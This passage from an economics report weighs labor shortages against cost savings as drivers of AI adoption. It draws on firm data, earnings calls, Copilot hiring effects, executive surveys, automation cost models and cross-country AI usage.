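The skills firms were looking for can support either explanation. Unfilled jobs predicted AI adoption only in firms that were recruiting people with degrees, and the same was true of firms recruiting in science, technology, engineering or math. Carioli and colleagues suggest that AI helped less qualified staff do some of the missing specialists' work. But a firm that advertised for computer scientists in 2017 may already have been planning to use AI. Failing to find them could then have delayed adoption, because the firm needed people to install the system. Shortages were still associated with more adoption, which gives some support to the scarcity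 explanation.

The link between unfilled jobs and AI adoption persisted in later surveys. Carioli and colleagues followed 2,183 of the firms through the 2025 survey. Firms with any unfilled jobs in 2017 were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report using AI in at least one later survey, and the gap was about the same among firms that had not adopted AI by 2019. The original result, which rested on 86 adopters, is therefore less likely to be due to chance.

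The link between unfilled jobs in 2017 and later AI adoption doesn't show that AI did the work of the missing employees. Few jobs that were open in 2017 could still have been open in 2024, so the 2017 figures must reflect something more lasting about these firms, such as a location where hiring is always hard or a habit of expanding. Whether a firm had any unfilled jobs also predicted adoption more clearly than how many it had. If firms were using AI to cover unfilled jobs, those with more of them should have had more reason to adopt it.

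### Labor shortages in earnings calls

American data make growth a less likely explanation. Managers of public companies discuss results with investors in quarterly earnings calls. Harford, He and Qiu (2026), in *Firm-Level Labor Shortage Exposure*, used a language model to find sentences about labor shortages in 119,004 of these calls, held by 4,261 companies between 2005 and 2021. Companies that discussed shortages more later employed more AI specialists and produced more AI patents.

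These companies' profits and stock returns were slightly lower over the following year, so they were not simply thriving. They also produced more patents for production methods, but not clearly more of other kinds. A company that was just expanding would probably have developed more new products too.

Companies' responses depended on their access to finance and their power to set wages. Companies that had trouble raising finance increased pay more and invested less in labor-saving technology. Like the Japanese care homes with no budget for robots, they had a reason to automate but couldn't afford to. Companies with more power to set wages raised pay less and relied more on new production methods. The fruit grower who would have to give every picker a raise to attract a few more has the same incentive to change production methods instead.

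Harford and colleagues counted complaints about "wage pressure" as signs of a shortage, so their measure cannot distinguish high wages from a lack of workers. Their AI measures capture companies that develop AI themselves, so a restaurant chain that bought an AI ordering system because it was short of staff would not count unless it also hired AI specialists or filed patents.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis have also used earnings calls to study labor shortages. The bank's *Can Earnings Calls Be Used to Gauge Labor Market Tightness?* (2024) explains that official American vacancy figures cover industries, regions and broad size groups but not individual companies. In *Does Worker Scarcity Spur Investment, Automation and Productivity?*, Dueholm, Kalyani and Ozkan (2024) concluded from the calls that higher wages and hiring difficulties had led some firms to invest in automation.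 According to Ostertag's summary in *Fact of the Week* (2024), companies that mentioned labor shortages were also more likely to mention automation and to increase their investment. These findings are correlations, and managers may talk about automation without buying any.

In a follow-up paper, *Theory Meets Textual Analysis*, Kalyani and Ozkan (2025) try to measure the full cost of one more worker, including recruitment, training and retention. A firm that finds labor more expensive should spend relatively more on other inputs, such as materials. Kalyani and Ozkan therefore check how a firm's spending on materials changes when its managers talk more about wages, shortages or hiring, and use the results to combine these topics into a single measure of labor cost pressure.

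Firms under more pressure invested more, especially in industries with a lot of routine manual work. Their productivity also grew faster, but only in those industries. Manufacturers passed almost none of the extra labor cost on to their customers, while service companies passed on much more. Like the lettuce growers who lost their braceros, many service companies may have had no machine that could do the work. If so, AI could give them an option they did not have for most of the period, which began in 2002.

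The measure deliberately combines shortages and costs. That fits the adoption rule and is a sensible way to predict investment, but Kalyani and Ozkan cannot use it to show which driver mattered more.

### GitHub Copilot and the fall in technical hiring

Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spread while demand for programmers was falling, although a shortage of programmers would be an obvious reason to buy it. Technical hiring at the companies Raymond and Dillon studied began to drop in March 2022, ten months before the business version of Copilot went on sale. The average company made about 55 technical hires a quarter in 2022 and 39 in 2024. Copilot accounts for between a tenth and a half of that decline, depending on the assumptions. Raymond and Dillon attribute the rest to other causes, possibly including higher interest rates and a correction after overhiring during the pandemic. By mid-2025,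 62 percent of the companies had bought Copilot.

A general shortage of programmers cannot explain why AI adoption kept rising while companies recruited fewer programmers, though some companies may still have struggled to find particular specialists.

Purchasing routines had a large effect on when companies adopted Copilot. A scheduled software review makes buying easier because a company's legal, security and finance staff are already meeting. A year after such a review, a company was about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than if its review had not yet come up. Review dates are unrelated to wages or vacancies, yet they shifted adoption by months. Studies that look only at labor costs and shortages will miss these delays.

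After a year, technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower at companies that had reached their review than at those that had not. Only about a fifth of the companies had adopted Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those companies must have been several times larger. From this, Raymond and Dillon estimate that hiring at those companies fell by 29 percent, with a wide margin of error that runs from a fall of about 61 percent to a rise of about 9 percent. The evidence that hiring fell is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it fell.

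A fall in hiring suggests that Copilot did work that available people would otherwise have done. If companies had used it only for jobs they couldn't fill, they would have hired as many people as before. So whatever their reasons for buying it, the effect looks more like cost savings than relief from a shortage. Departures didn't rise, so the savings came from hiring fewer people.

The time that job advertisements stayed open is also weak evidence against the scarcity explanation. Suppose a company advertises ten jobs, of which eight take one month to fill and two take six months, for an average of two months. If Copilot lets the company drop the two difficult jobs, the average falls to one month, but if the company drops easy and difficult jobs in equal proportion, the average stays at two. Raymond and Dillon found about 14 percent fewer open advertisements and no clear change in how long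 they stayed open. The evidence is weak because the duration of advertisements had already been shifting before the reviews.

The kinds of workers companies hired are better evidence of whether they lacked applicants. Among companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not clearly change. Entry-level jobs usually attract plenty of applicants. Companies also became more selective about experienced engineers, hiring people who had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have a graduate degree, which would be odd if applicants were scarce.

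Companies that bought Copilot generally bought licenses for most of their technical staff. A software license is easy to extend to everyone, whereas a picking machine bought to replace two missing pickers does the work of two. A company that first tries AI because it can't fill a few jobs may therefore end up using it for work it could easily have hired people to do. Unfilled jobs could then explain why some German firms started using AI, while cost savings could explain more of what happens to hiring afterward.

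## Surveys asking companies why they automate

Company data can show that a firm was short of staff and later adopted AI, but not why its managers made that choice. Several surveys have asked managers directly. American managers mostly name savings, quality or productivity, while Japanese managers most often name a shortage of workers. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as a shortage, which could be an unfilled job, a lack of skilled applicants or high wages.

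### Cost savings in the 2024 CFO Survey

Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run the CFO Survey, which questions American chief financial officers every quarter. The first round of 2024 ran from February 20 to March 8, and 436 firms responded. About half had used technology in the previous 12 months to automate tasks that employees had been doing. *The Impact of Automation on Firm Performance and Expectations* (Meyer and Weitz, 2024) reports that over 85 percent of these firms chose cost savings as a motivation and roughly 60 percent chose quality control, with several answers allowed.

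Of the answers Meyer and Weitz mention, "skills gap" is the closest to difficulty hiring. Quality control came second, so no more than about 60 percent of the firms can have chosen "skills gap." Some of those firms might have chosen it because their existing staff can't do the work, rather than because they have trouble hiring.

The next round, which closed on June 3, gave about 450 executives a different set of answers to choose from. The Richmond Fed's *U.S. Companies Ramp Up Automation and AI as Inflation Persists* (2024) reports that 58 percent of the firms that had automated wanted to improve product quality, 49 percent to increase output, 47 percent to reduce labor costs and 33 percent to substitute for workers.

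Both rounds asked about the previous 12 months and mostly overlapped, so firms' reasons are unlikely to have changed much between them. The difference between 85 and 47 percent probably comes from the wording. "Cost savings" also covers savings on materials, energy and correcting mistakes, so many of the firms that chose it may not have been thinking mainly about pay. "Substitute for workers" is ambiguous too, because it can mean replacing current workers or automating work that the firm can't find workers to do.

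Some of the savings may still reflect scarce labor. Meyer and Weitz found that firms whose wage bills grew faster in 2023 were more likely to have automated, and they take this as a sign that high labor costs drove some of the purchases. But a wage bill also grows when a firm hires, even if each worker costs the same as before. A company that pays 100 people $50,000 each adds $400,000 to its wage bill whether it gives everyone an 8 percent raise or hires eight more people at the old rate.

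### Motives for investing in AI

The same institutions asked about AI at the end of 2025. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers from 734 financial executives. Of these, 602 answered the CFO Survey between November 11 and December 8, and the rest answered a supplementary survey by mid-January. About 59 percent of the firms had invested in AI during the previous year.

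Executives at those firms rated nine possible motivations from 0 (not at all important) to 4 (extremely important). The average ratings below come from the *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (2026). Large firms have at least 500 employees.

| Motivation | Large firms | Small firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving production efficiency | 2.93 | 2.84 | 2.88 |
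| Improving labor productivity | 2.78 | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Reducing labor costs | 2.30 | 1.86 | 2.01 |
| Reducing other costs | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.80 |

None of the nine reasons the survey listed for investing in AI was a labor shortage or difficulty hiring, although executives could write in another reason. The survey therefore can't show how shortages rank against cost savings.

*How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), an earlier summary of the results, concludes that productivity, not cost reduction, was the main driver of AI investment. But the two are hard to separate, because the questionnaire defined labor productivity as output or revenue per worker, and producing more per worker at the same pay lowers the labor cost of each unit.

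Suppose an office has 10 clerks who each process 100 invoices a day, and AI raises this to 125.

| What happens next | Clerks | Invoices a day | Likely reason for using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office lets two clerks go | 8 | 1,000 | Lower labor costs |
| Two clerks leave and nobody suitable applies | 8 | 1,000 | Labor shortage |
| The office takes on more customers | 10 | 1,250 | Growth |

In all three cases, the manager could truthfully give labor productivity as the reason.

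Executives' job forecasts suggest that "efficiency" sometimes means employing fewer people. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that rated reducing labor costs as a very or extremely important reason to invest in AI expected it to lower their 2026 employment by about 1 percentage point more than other firms investing in AI did. For firms that rated production efficiency as highly, the difference was about 0.6 points. Neither group reported a clearly different effect on jobs in 2025.

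Among firms that had not invested in AI, about 42 percent considered the technology too immature, 36 percent said their workers lacked the training to use it, and only 18 percent found it too expensive. But immature technology can also be expensive to use if staff have to check and correct everything it produces.

The first CFO Survey of 2026 asked 473 firms about investment more generally. The Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds planned to buy equipment, and that about a quarter of those, or roughly one in six of all firms surveyed, wanted to do so at least partly to reduce their reliance on labor. Firms more often cited replacing or repairing equipment, or adding capacity.

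### Census Bureau surveys

In its 2019 Annual Business Survey, the US Census Bureau asked companies why they adopted AI. *Motivation for artificial intelligence technology adoption and utilization*, published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), gives results for about 141,000 companies that used AI between 2016 and 2018.

| Reason for adopting AI | All industries | Manufacturing |
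|---|---|---|
| Improve the quality or reliability of processes | 49.4% | 54.8% |
| Upgrade outdated processes | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Automate tasks performed by labor | 27.6% | 38.3% |
| Expand the range of goods or services | 23.9% | 25.5% |
| Adopt standards and accreditation | 11.8% | 13.1% |
| Some other reason | 18.2% | 13.7% |

The list did not include cost or a shortage of workers. Companies with either motive could have chosen the option of automating tasks, so the 27.6 percent figure combines the two drivers. It also dates from before ChatGPT's release, when AI was less able to do office work.

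The Census Bureau's later questions on AI have partly been about how companies use it. The *Proposed Supplement Questions*, written for an AI supplement to the bureau's more frequent business survey, asked how companies had used AI "in relation to labor and equipment," and one of the options was replacing tasks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) describes a second supplement, which began in November 2025 and asks companies that don't use AI why they don't.

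### Japanese and German companies

In July 2024 Nikkei Research surveyed 506 Japanese companies for Reuters, and about 250 replied. The Express Tribune reports that 60 percent cited coping with a worker shortage as a goal of adopting AI, 53 percent cited cutting labor costs, and 36 percent cited speeding up research and development. Only 24 percent had already introduced AI and another 35 percent planned to, so some of these answers may describe what companies hoped to gain from AI they had not yet adopted.

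Companies could choose several objectives. The shares that chose the labor shortage and labor costs, 60 and 53 percent, add up to 113 percent, so at least 13 percent of companies chose both, and the overlap could be much larger. A manager who can't find staff and has to pay more for those who do apply has reason to choose both.

German human resources managers put less emphasis on labor shortages, at least when explaining why their own departments used AI. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026) describes a survey in which they ranked their organizations' five most important reasons for using AI tools. Most saw AI as a way to increase efficiency, reduce costs or streamline processes, though a shortage of skilled workers also influenced adoption. These tools mainly support work such as screening applicants, so we can't infer from the answers why a German factory or hospital would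 use AI.

### Why the rankings differ

Japan's labor shortage is probably one reason its companies mention shortages more often than American companies do. But the Japanese survey listed addressing a worker shortage as an objective and the American AI surveys didn't, so comparing the rankings directly would exaggerate the difference between the countries.

The type of scale also affects the results. The surveys that let companies choose several answers count every company that considers a motive relevant, even if it made little difference to the decision. Average ratings hide disagreement between firms. Reducing labor costs would average 2 if every firm called it moderately important, but also if half called it extremely important and half not important at all. In the second case, half the firms might be investing mainly to cut labor costs.

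Large firms rated every motivation for using AI higher than small firms did, and the gap was widest for reducing labor costs. Large firms made up about 22 percent of the sample, so the average mostly reflects small firms. But each large firm employs many more people, so the average probably understates how much labor savings matter for jobs.

Managers' answers also depend on their concerns at the time. Costs had been rising unusually fast before the first survey of 2024, which may have made cost savings a more obvious answer. In June 2024, finding and retaining the right employees was still among finance chiefs' top three concerns. The Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook for 2026* (2025) reports that tariffs were the top concern by the end of 2025. Its *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) reports that slightly fewer firms were hiring and many more were laying off workers in the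 second quarter of 2026. A company that started using AI during a labor shortage might give a different reason if surveyed once applicants were easier to find.

Even a single survey conducted in one month could not fully separate labor scarcity from cost savings, because finance chiefs often see a shortage as a higher cost. It would be better to ask whether the company would still have bought the technology if it could have hired enough people at its current pay. A fruit grower who bought a machine because it had become cheaper would answer yes, while one who bought it only because they couldn't find pickers would answer no.

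### Explanations for the public and for investors

Companies might also adjust their explanation to the audience. Blaming a labor shortage sounds better to staff and customers, because it suggests that nobody will lose their job. Investors may prefer to hear about savings.

These surveys contain little evidence that companies cite worker shortages to look good. The Japanese companies answered anonymously, which should have reduced the pressure to give a flattering reason, and they still chose the worker shortage most often. American managers also discuss shortages openly with investors on earnings calls.

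But anonymous answers can still be self-serving, and a company can mention a labor shortage on an earnings call without giving it as the reason for buying a machine. A proper test would compare how the same company explained the same purchase to investors, to the press and in a confidential survey.

### Stated motives and later behavior

Companies that automate to save money do not necessarily hire fewer people. In the first survey of 2024, about 60 percent of automating firms kept hiring at the same rate. Since over 85 percent had named cost savings as a reason for automating, at least 45 percent must have been in both groups. They may have saved on things other than staff, or used the technology to handle more work. The firms that kept hiring at the same rate expected their employment to grow by 5.5 percent on average in 2024. Those that had slowed hiring, left jobs open or laid people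 off because of automation expected almost no growth.

Executives' answers in the AI survey are more consistent with each other. They rated labor savings as only moderately important and expected AI to reduce total American employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026. Large firms expected a decrease of 0.7 percent, while small firms expected a slight increase. The Census Bureau (2025) similarly found that most businesses adopting new technology, including AI, reported no change in their number of workers in 2022. However, a more recent Census Bureau study, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues), links broader use of AI to decreases in employment.

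Managers can report no effect on employment even when AI is replacing a good deal of hiring in one department, so these small effects could be consistent with Raymond and Dillon's estimate that adopting GitHub Copilot reduced technical hiring by 29 percent. If a company with 1,000 employees normally hires 20 programmers a year, a 29 percent fall means about six fewer hires, or 0.6 percent of its workforce. The smallest decrease the CFO Survey offered was 1 to 5 percent, so the company's finance chief would probably choose "little to no change," which Baslandze and colleagues count as zero.

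Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) checked more directly whether companies' motives predict results. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, they combined the reasons from the 2019 Census survey with later data on each industry's output, inputs and productivity. They could then check, for example, whether industries where many companies wanted to automate tasks later used less labor. They found some links between motives and changes in production, including more intensive use of research and development. But they often found no clear connection, according to BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*.

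That is only weak evidence that companies misreported their goals or failed to achieve them. Few companies used AI in 2016 to 2018, so even large savings at those companies might not show up in industry-wide figures. According to the BEA summary, the data are too coarse to isolate the effects.

Surveys of motives also leave out companies that had the same problem but did not automate. A finding that 60 percent of AI adopters are short of workers means little if 60 percent of other companies are too. In the German company data, which allow this comparison, unfilled jobs could account for at most about a quarter of AI adoption. Many managers who name a shortage may sincerely believe it was the reason, but their companies might have adopted AI anyway.

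Shortages don't predict AI use very well in Japan either. OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace* reports that employees of moderately short-staffed companies use AI more than those of adequately staffed ones, but that employees of severely short-staffed companies do not. The OECD suggests that AI may already have turned some severe shortages into moderate ones, or that severely short-staffed companies struggle to introduce anything new. Construction firms, hotels and restaurants are the most likely to report shortages. But makers of cars and other transportation equipment lead in using or considering AI robots, according to Aaj News' *One in three Japan firms using or considering AI robots* (2026).

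## Projections of how much AI adoption each driver could support

Managers' stated motives mostly concern AI that their companies have already bought. For cost savings, economists project how much further companies could profitably adopt AI by comparing its estimated cost for each task with the pay of the people who do the task now. For labor scarcity, the nearest equivalent is the number of job openings, so "scarcity" in this section refers to job openings unless noted otherwise.

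### A cost model for computer vision

Many forecasts count the jobs "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do some of the work. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked how much of that work would be worth automating. They studied computer vision (AI that interprets images) and assumed that companies would develop a separate system for each task. Their figures are now out of date, but their model is still useful for working out what has changed.

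"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients, such as for spoilage. A camera and a trained AI system could do this instead, but that would save the bakery only about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to develop and run.

The bakery could justify the system if it had enough bakers:

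bakers needed = yearly cost of the system / (yearly pay × share of time spent checking).

If the system cost a hypothetical $100,000 a year, the bakery would need 35 bakers to justify the expense. With only five, it would have to be paying each about $333,000 a year, and no ordinary shortage of bakers would raise pay that much. An unfilled job wouldn't justify the system either, because checking ingredients takes the five bakers a combined 30 percent of one full-time job, too little for the system to make up for a missing baker.

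Svanberg and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 414 visual tasks in the American economy. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated what an equally accurate AI system would cost over five years. Some costs, such as engineers' time, are much the same for any system. Data and training cost more when a task demands higher accuracy, and running costs rise with the amount of work. They found that tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the pay for visual work.

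Most companies were too small to automate much of their visual work profitably. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a later summary by some of the same researchers, reports that even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

The model counts only the wages that AI would save, so a labor shortage affects its results only by raising wages. It leaves out companies that would pay more for AI than a worker costs, such as a fruit grower who can't find pickers.

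### General models and the cost of getting started

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that companies can now start with a general model that already does many tasks reasonably well, instead of building one from scratch. The model is accurate enough for some tasks, but for many others a company still has to pay for extra data and training.

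A general model is cheap to start using partly because its developer spreads the cost over many customers. The 2024 cost model included a similar case, in which providers serve whole industries at competitive prices. According to Brookings, up to 88 percent of visual work (measured by pay) would be worth automating in that case, compared with 23 percent if each company built its own systems.

Brookings also warns that ready-made vision models still need costly adjustment for each use, and that adoption will slow if data or staff costs fall more slowly than computing costs. Models have since improved a great deal, so fewer tasks probably need this adjustment, but someone still has to connect the model to the company's records and check its output.

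Suppose a ready-made app could check the bakery's ingredients for $3,000 a year. With only five bakers, the bakery could then save $11,000 a year, but only if it could cut their hours or sell more bread. If all five still had to work the same shifts, the app would save nothing.

A shortage of computer chips would raise the cost of AI. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that computing would get about 22 percent cheaper every year. Their formula implies that if its price stayed the same, running a system for five years would cost about 40 percent more, while engineers and data would cost the same. Expensive chips would therefore matter little to a small bakery, whose main cost is setting up the system, but a lot to a company that runs AI agents around the clock.

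### When partial automation beats full automation

The 2024 model compared a worker with an AI system that does the whole task equally well. Li and colleagues let companies choose how much of the task to automate. In a simplified form of their model, the cost of a task is

*W*(1 − *vr*) + *K*(*r*),

where *W* is what the company would pay people to do the whole task, *v* is the share of the task that is visual, and *r* is the share of the visual work that AI takes over. *K*(*r*) is the cost of AI accurate enough to take over that share. This cost rises more and more steeply as the AI gets closer to the accuracy the task requires, so a company may do best to stop early and leave the remaining work to people.

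A hypothetical hospital pays $100,000 a year to have people read scans. An AI system that takes over 80 percent of the work costs $20,000 a year, one that takes over 95 percent costs $45,000, and one that does all of it costs $150,000. The table shows the hospital's total yearly spending on staff and AI, depending on how many hospitals split the cost of the AI.

| Share of the work AI takes over | Hospital pays for AI alone | 10 hospitals share the cost | 100 hospitals share the cost |
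|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $40,000 | $22,000 | $20,200 |
| 95% | $50,000 | $9,500 | $5,450 |
| 100% | $150,000 | $15,000 | $1,500 |

A hospital on its own does best with 80 percent automation, and one that shares the cost with 99 others does best with full automation. Higher wages also favor more automation. If staff cost twice as much, the hospital on its own would choose 95 percent automation.

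To estimate the costs, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 set-ups, varying the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of categories it had to tell apart. They estimate that a small system could save about 80 percent of the labor when a task has two possible answers, such as whether a part is defective, but only 35 percent when it has 500. With a larger system, the estimates rise to 91 and 75 percent.

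The model implies that about 11 percent of the pay for visual work at American companies is worth automating if each company develops its own AI. Most of that, 8.4 percentage points, comes from partial automation. More than 99.99 percent of companies would not automate at all, because nearly all of them are small. The 11 percent is lower than the earlier 23 percent partly because it counts only the labor that AI saves, while the earlier figure counted the full pay for every task worth automating, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI has become less worthwhile.

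If companies across the whole economy shared each system, 99.6 percent of the pay for visual work would be worth automating, and almost all of this would be full automation. "Full" here covers only the visual part of a task, so people might still do the rest. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only for companies that develop their own AI, and the argument weakens the more companies buy from shared providers.

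### Low wages and the delay in replacing freelancers

In *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) gives low pay as one reason clients have been slow to replace Kenyan freelancers with AI, but does not measure the wage at which replacing them would save money. Latif bases this interpretation on earlier research, a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi, and interviews with 20 of them, with the survey and interviews both done in 2024.

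The interviews also suggest other reasons for the delay. One web developer said clients had tried AI for writing but found problems with quality, so they still needed someone to edit the text. A customer support worker said that when her American employer automated its replies to customers, it reassigned her to make the changes customers requested, which the AI couldn't do.

A hypothetical example shows how long low pay alone might delay replacement. A freelancer needs an hour to write a product description. AI can draft it, but someone paid the same rate has to spend 15 minutes checking the draft.

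| | Freelancer earning $25 an hour | Freelancer earning $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without AI | $25.00 | $5.00 |
| Cost of checking the AI's draft | $6.25 | $1.25 |
| Most the client would pay for the draft | $18.75 | $3.75 |

AI has to be five times cheaper to replace the second freelancer than to replace the first. Reaching that lower price takes about 2.3 years longer if the price of AI halves every year, and more than seven years longer if it falls by 20 percent a year. For a short piece of text, the price may already be low enough in both cases, and the quality of the draft would then matter more than the freelancer's pay.

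Low pay has not protected freelancing as a whole. Latif cites an estimate that jobs on one major platform fell by 24 percent within two years of ChatGPT's release. The web developer was not very worried in a March 2024 interview, but six months later he told Latif that he was struggling to find similar work.

### Job openings compared with all paid work

A rough calculation for the United States shows how much AI adoption each driver could support. American employers had 7.7 million job openings in October 2026, according to *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (Newsroom America, 2026). *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) puts the openings rate at 4.6 percent, so 46 of every 1,000 jobs were open and 954 were filled.

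Retirements could add to the shortage. The headline figures don't list them separately but allow a rough estimate. About 3.3 percent of workers left their jobs in October. Quits accounted for 2.1 percentage points and layoffs for 1 point, which leaves a little under 0.2 percent a month, or roughly 2 percent a year, for retirements, deaths and other exits. Because of rounding, the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 3.5 percent a year. But 2 percent is plausible, because 2.2 percent of workers would retire each year if people worked for about 45 years and the workforce stayed the same size.

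Retirements add to scarcity only when nobody takes over the job, and most retirees have successors, so the table includes a moderate case and an extreme one. It assumes that AI could do half the work in every job, filled or open. For open jobs, it also assumes that employers would use AI for all of that half at any price, which favors the scarcity explanation as much as possible. For filled jobs, it counts only the share that would be cheaper to automate, based on the estimates for computer vision.

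| Work that AI could take over | Equivalent number of full-time jobs, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Jobs open now | 23 |
| Jobs open in five years if a quarter of retirees have no successor | 35 |
| Jobs open in five years if no retiree has a successor | 71 |
| Filled jobs, if each company develops its own AI (11% worth automating) | 52 |
| Filled jobs, if providers serve whole industries (88% worth automating) | 420 |

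Cost savings could support more than twice as much AI adoption as today's job openings could, even if every company had to develop its own AI. If providers served whole industries, cost savings could support about 18 times as much as openings. Only the extreme retirement case exceeds the lower of these two estimates for cost savings.

Cost savings could support more AI adoption than today's job openings once AI is cheaper than people for about 5 percent of the work it can do in filled jobs. This threshold would be the same if AI could do more or less than half of all work, because the same share applies to open and filled jobs.

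How much work is worth automating depends on what AI can do. Li and colleagues find that the tasks worth automating with computer vision alone account for less than 4 percent of all American pay, even if the whole economy shares each system. Cost savings can support very large-scale adoption only if other kinds of AI, such as language models, can do much more of people's work at a similar cost advantage.

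Shortages also don't grow steadily. The job openings rate peaked at 7.5 percent in March 2022, fell to 4 percent by December 2025 and has since recovered slightly. If a company sold AI only for jobs that employers couldn't fill, its potential market would have shrunk by almost two-fifths between the peak and October 2026.

### How fast falling prices open up new uses

A price cut by an AI provider can reach customers in many occupations and countries at once, and each of them may have tasks for which AI was almost worth adopting. A labor shortage, by contrast, mostly raises pay in the affected occupation.

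Price cuts have to be large to make much difference. According to Brookings, some visual tasks would not be worth automating even if the system cost only $1,000, while others would justify spending $100 million. That range covers five tenfold steps, so each tenfold fall in cost can add, on average, at most about 20 percentage points to the share of visual tasks, weighted by pay, that is worth automating. Raising wages by some factor has the same effect as cutting the price of AI by that factor, so the two drivers can be compared directly.

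| Change | Approximate increase in the share of visual pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| AI costs fall by 90% | 20 points |
| AI costs halve | 6 points |
| Wages rise by 10% | 0.8 points |
| Wages rise by 1% | 0.1 points |

These are averages, so the increase could be larger over some price ranges than others. But ordinary wage rises have a much smaller effect than the price falls that are common in computing. Börschlein and colleagues' estimates for Germany suggest that even a severe shortage raises pay by only about as much as in the last row of the table.

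Sharing the cost of AI can have a more sudden effect than falling prices. Li and colleagues estimate that the share of pay for visual tasks worth automating jumps from 11 to 97 percent if all companies in a narrowly defined industry share a system instead of each developing their own. A provider that starts selling a good product to a whole industry could therefore make automation worthwhile for many companies at once.

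### Hidden shortages and other assumptions

Job openings understate scarcity because they include only jobs employers are actively trying to fill. A care home that closes beds because it can't find nurses may stop advertising, and a lettuce grower who expects to find no pickers may plant less. Some employers also cover missing staff with overtime. If the true shortage were twice the number of openings, it could support AI adoption equivalent to 46 jobs per 1,000, still slightly less than the lower estimate for cost savings. To match the higher estimate, the shortage would have to be about 18 times the number of openings.

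Openings also overstate scarcity because most of them are part of normal turnover. American employers hired 5.4 million people in October, so if nearly all openings end in a hire, the average job stays open for only about six weeks. An employer who expects to hire someone next month has little reason to automate the job.

The calculation also assumes that companies adopt AI whenever it would save them money. Economists told Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve that AI use is "wide but shallow" and that its pace depends more on firms than on the technology, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). If so, the figures for filled jobs show how much adoption could eventually pay for itself, which may be far more than companies manage within five years. AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators even though it had the money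 and the machines. A company that can't fill a job may act sooner because the work is not getting done.

Finally, the calculation leaves out work that companies would never have paid anyone to do, like keeping South Korea's unstaffed shops open at night. Companies will automate more of this work as AI gets cheaper, so including it would make the price of AI look even more important than scarcity.

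### Industries with older workers

The table assumes that AI can do as much of the work in open jobs as in filled ones. This probably overstates how much adoption scarcity could support, at least for shortages that come from aging. *Old workers, young machines* (Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that AI and robots can replace workers more readily in industries with younger workforces, such as finance, than in industries that employ many older people, such as farming and health care.

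Data on individual workers support the same conclusion. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, which uses an OECD survey of adults' skills, finds that younger workers do more of the work that AI could automate, and that exposure to automation falls quickly with age. When exposure also includes work that AI could only assist with, it is highest in middle age.

If AI could do only a fifth of the work in open jobs, instead of half, today's openings would support AI adoption equivalent to just 9 jobs per 1,000. A hospital may badly need to replace a retiring nurse but have little use for AI. A bank may have a reason to automate a job that AI can mostly do, even if it has plenty of young applicants.

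Job openings rose in some fields where AI seems especially likely to replace people. Irwin reports increases in October 2026 of 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services. Companies might use AI for some of these jobs instead of hiring. But job creation in many of these professions has been weak in recent years, so employers can probably find applicants, and they would be using AI more to save money than to fill jobs.

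AI could still ease staff shortages in health care indirectly, if people who would otherwise have worked in finance became nurses. They would need years of training, and hospitals would have to offer pay and conditions that attract them.

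## Data on where AI is being used, set against the two explanations

The two explanations predict different patterns of AI use, so the estimates of what each driver could support can be checked against where people have taken up AI.

| | If labor scarcity sets the pace | If cost savings set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Aging ones lead | High-wage ones lead, even with plenty of workers |
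| Industries | Care, construction and farming lead | Finance, software and other office work lead |
| Over time | Use slows when applicants return | Use keeps growing as AI gets cheaper |

Usage data rarely show whether an employer had unfilled vacancies, so this section treats labor as scarce where the population is aging or where employers in an industry often report trouble hiring.

### AI use in older and younger countries

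Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during the quarter. Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymized activity on its software, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The table shows rich countries in the first quarter of 2026. The Japanese figure comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's data.

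| Older or fast-aging countries | Share using AI | Younger countries | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 47.8% | United Arab Emirates | 70.1% |
| Spain | 44.2% | Singapore | 63.4% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | Ireland | 48.4% |
| Germany | 31.1% | New Zealand | 43.0% |
| Italy | 30.2% | Australia | 39.5% |
| Japan | 22.5% | United States | 31.3% |

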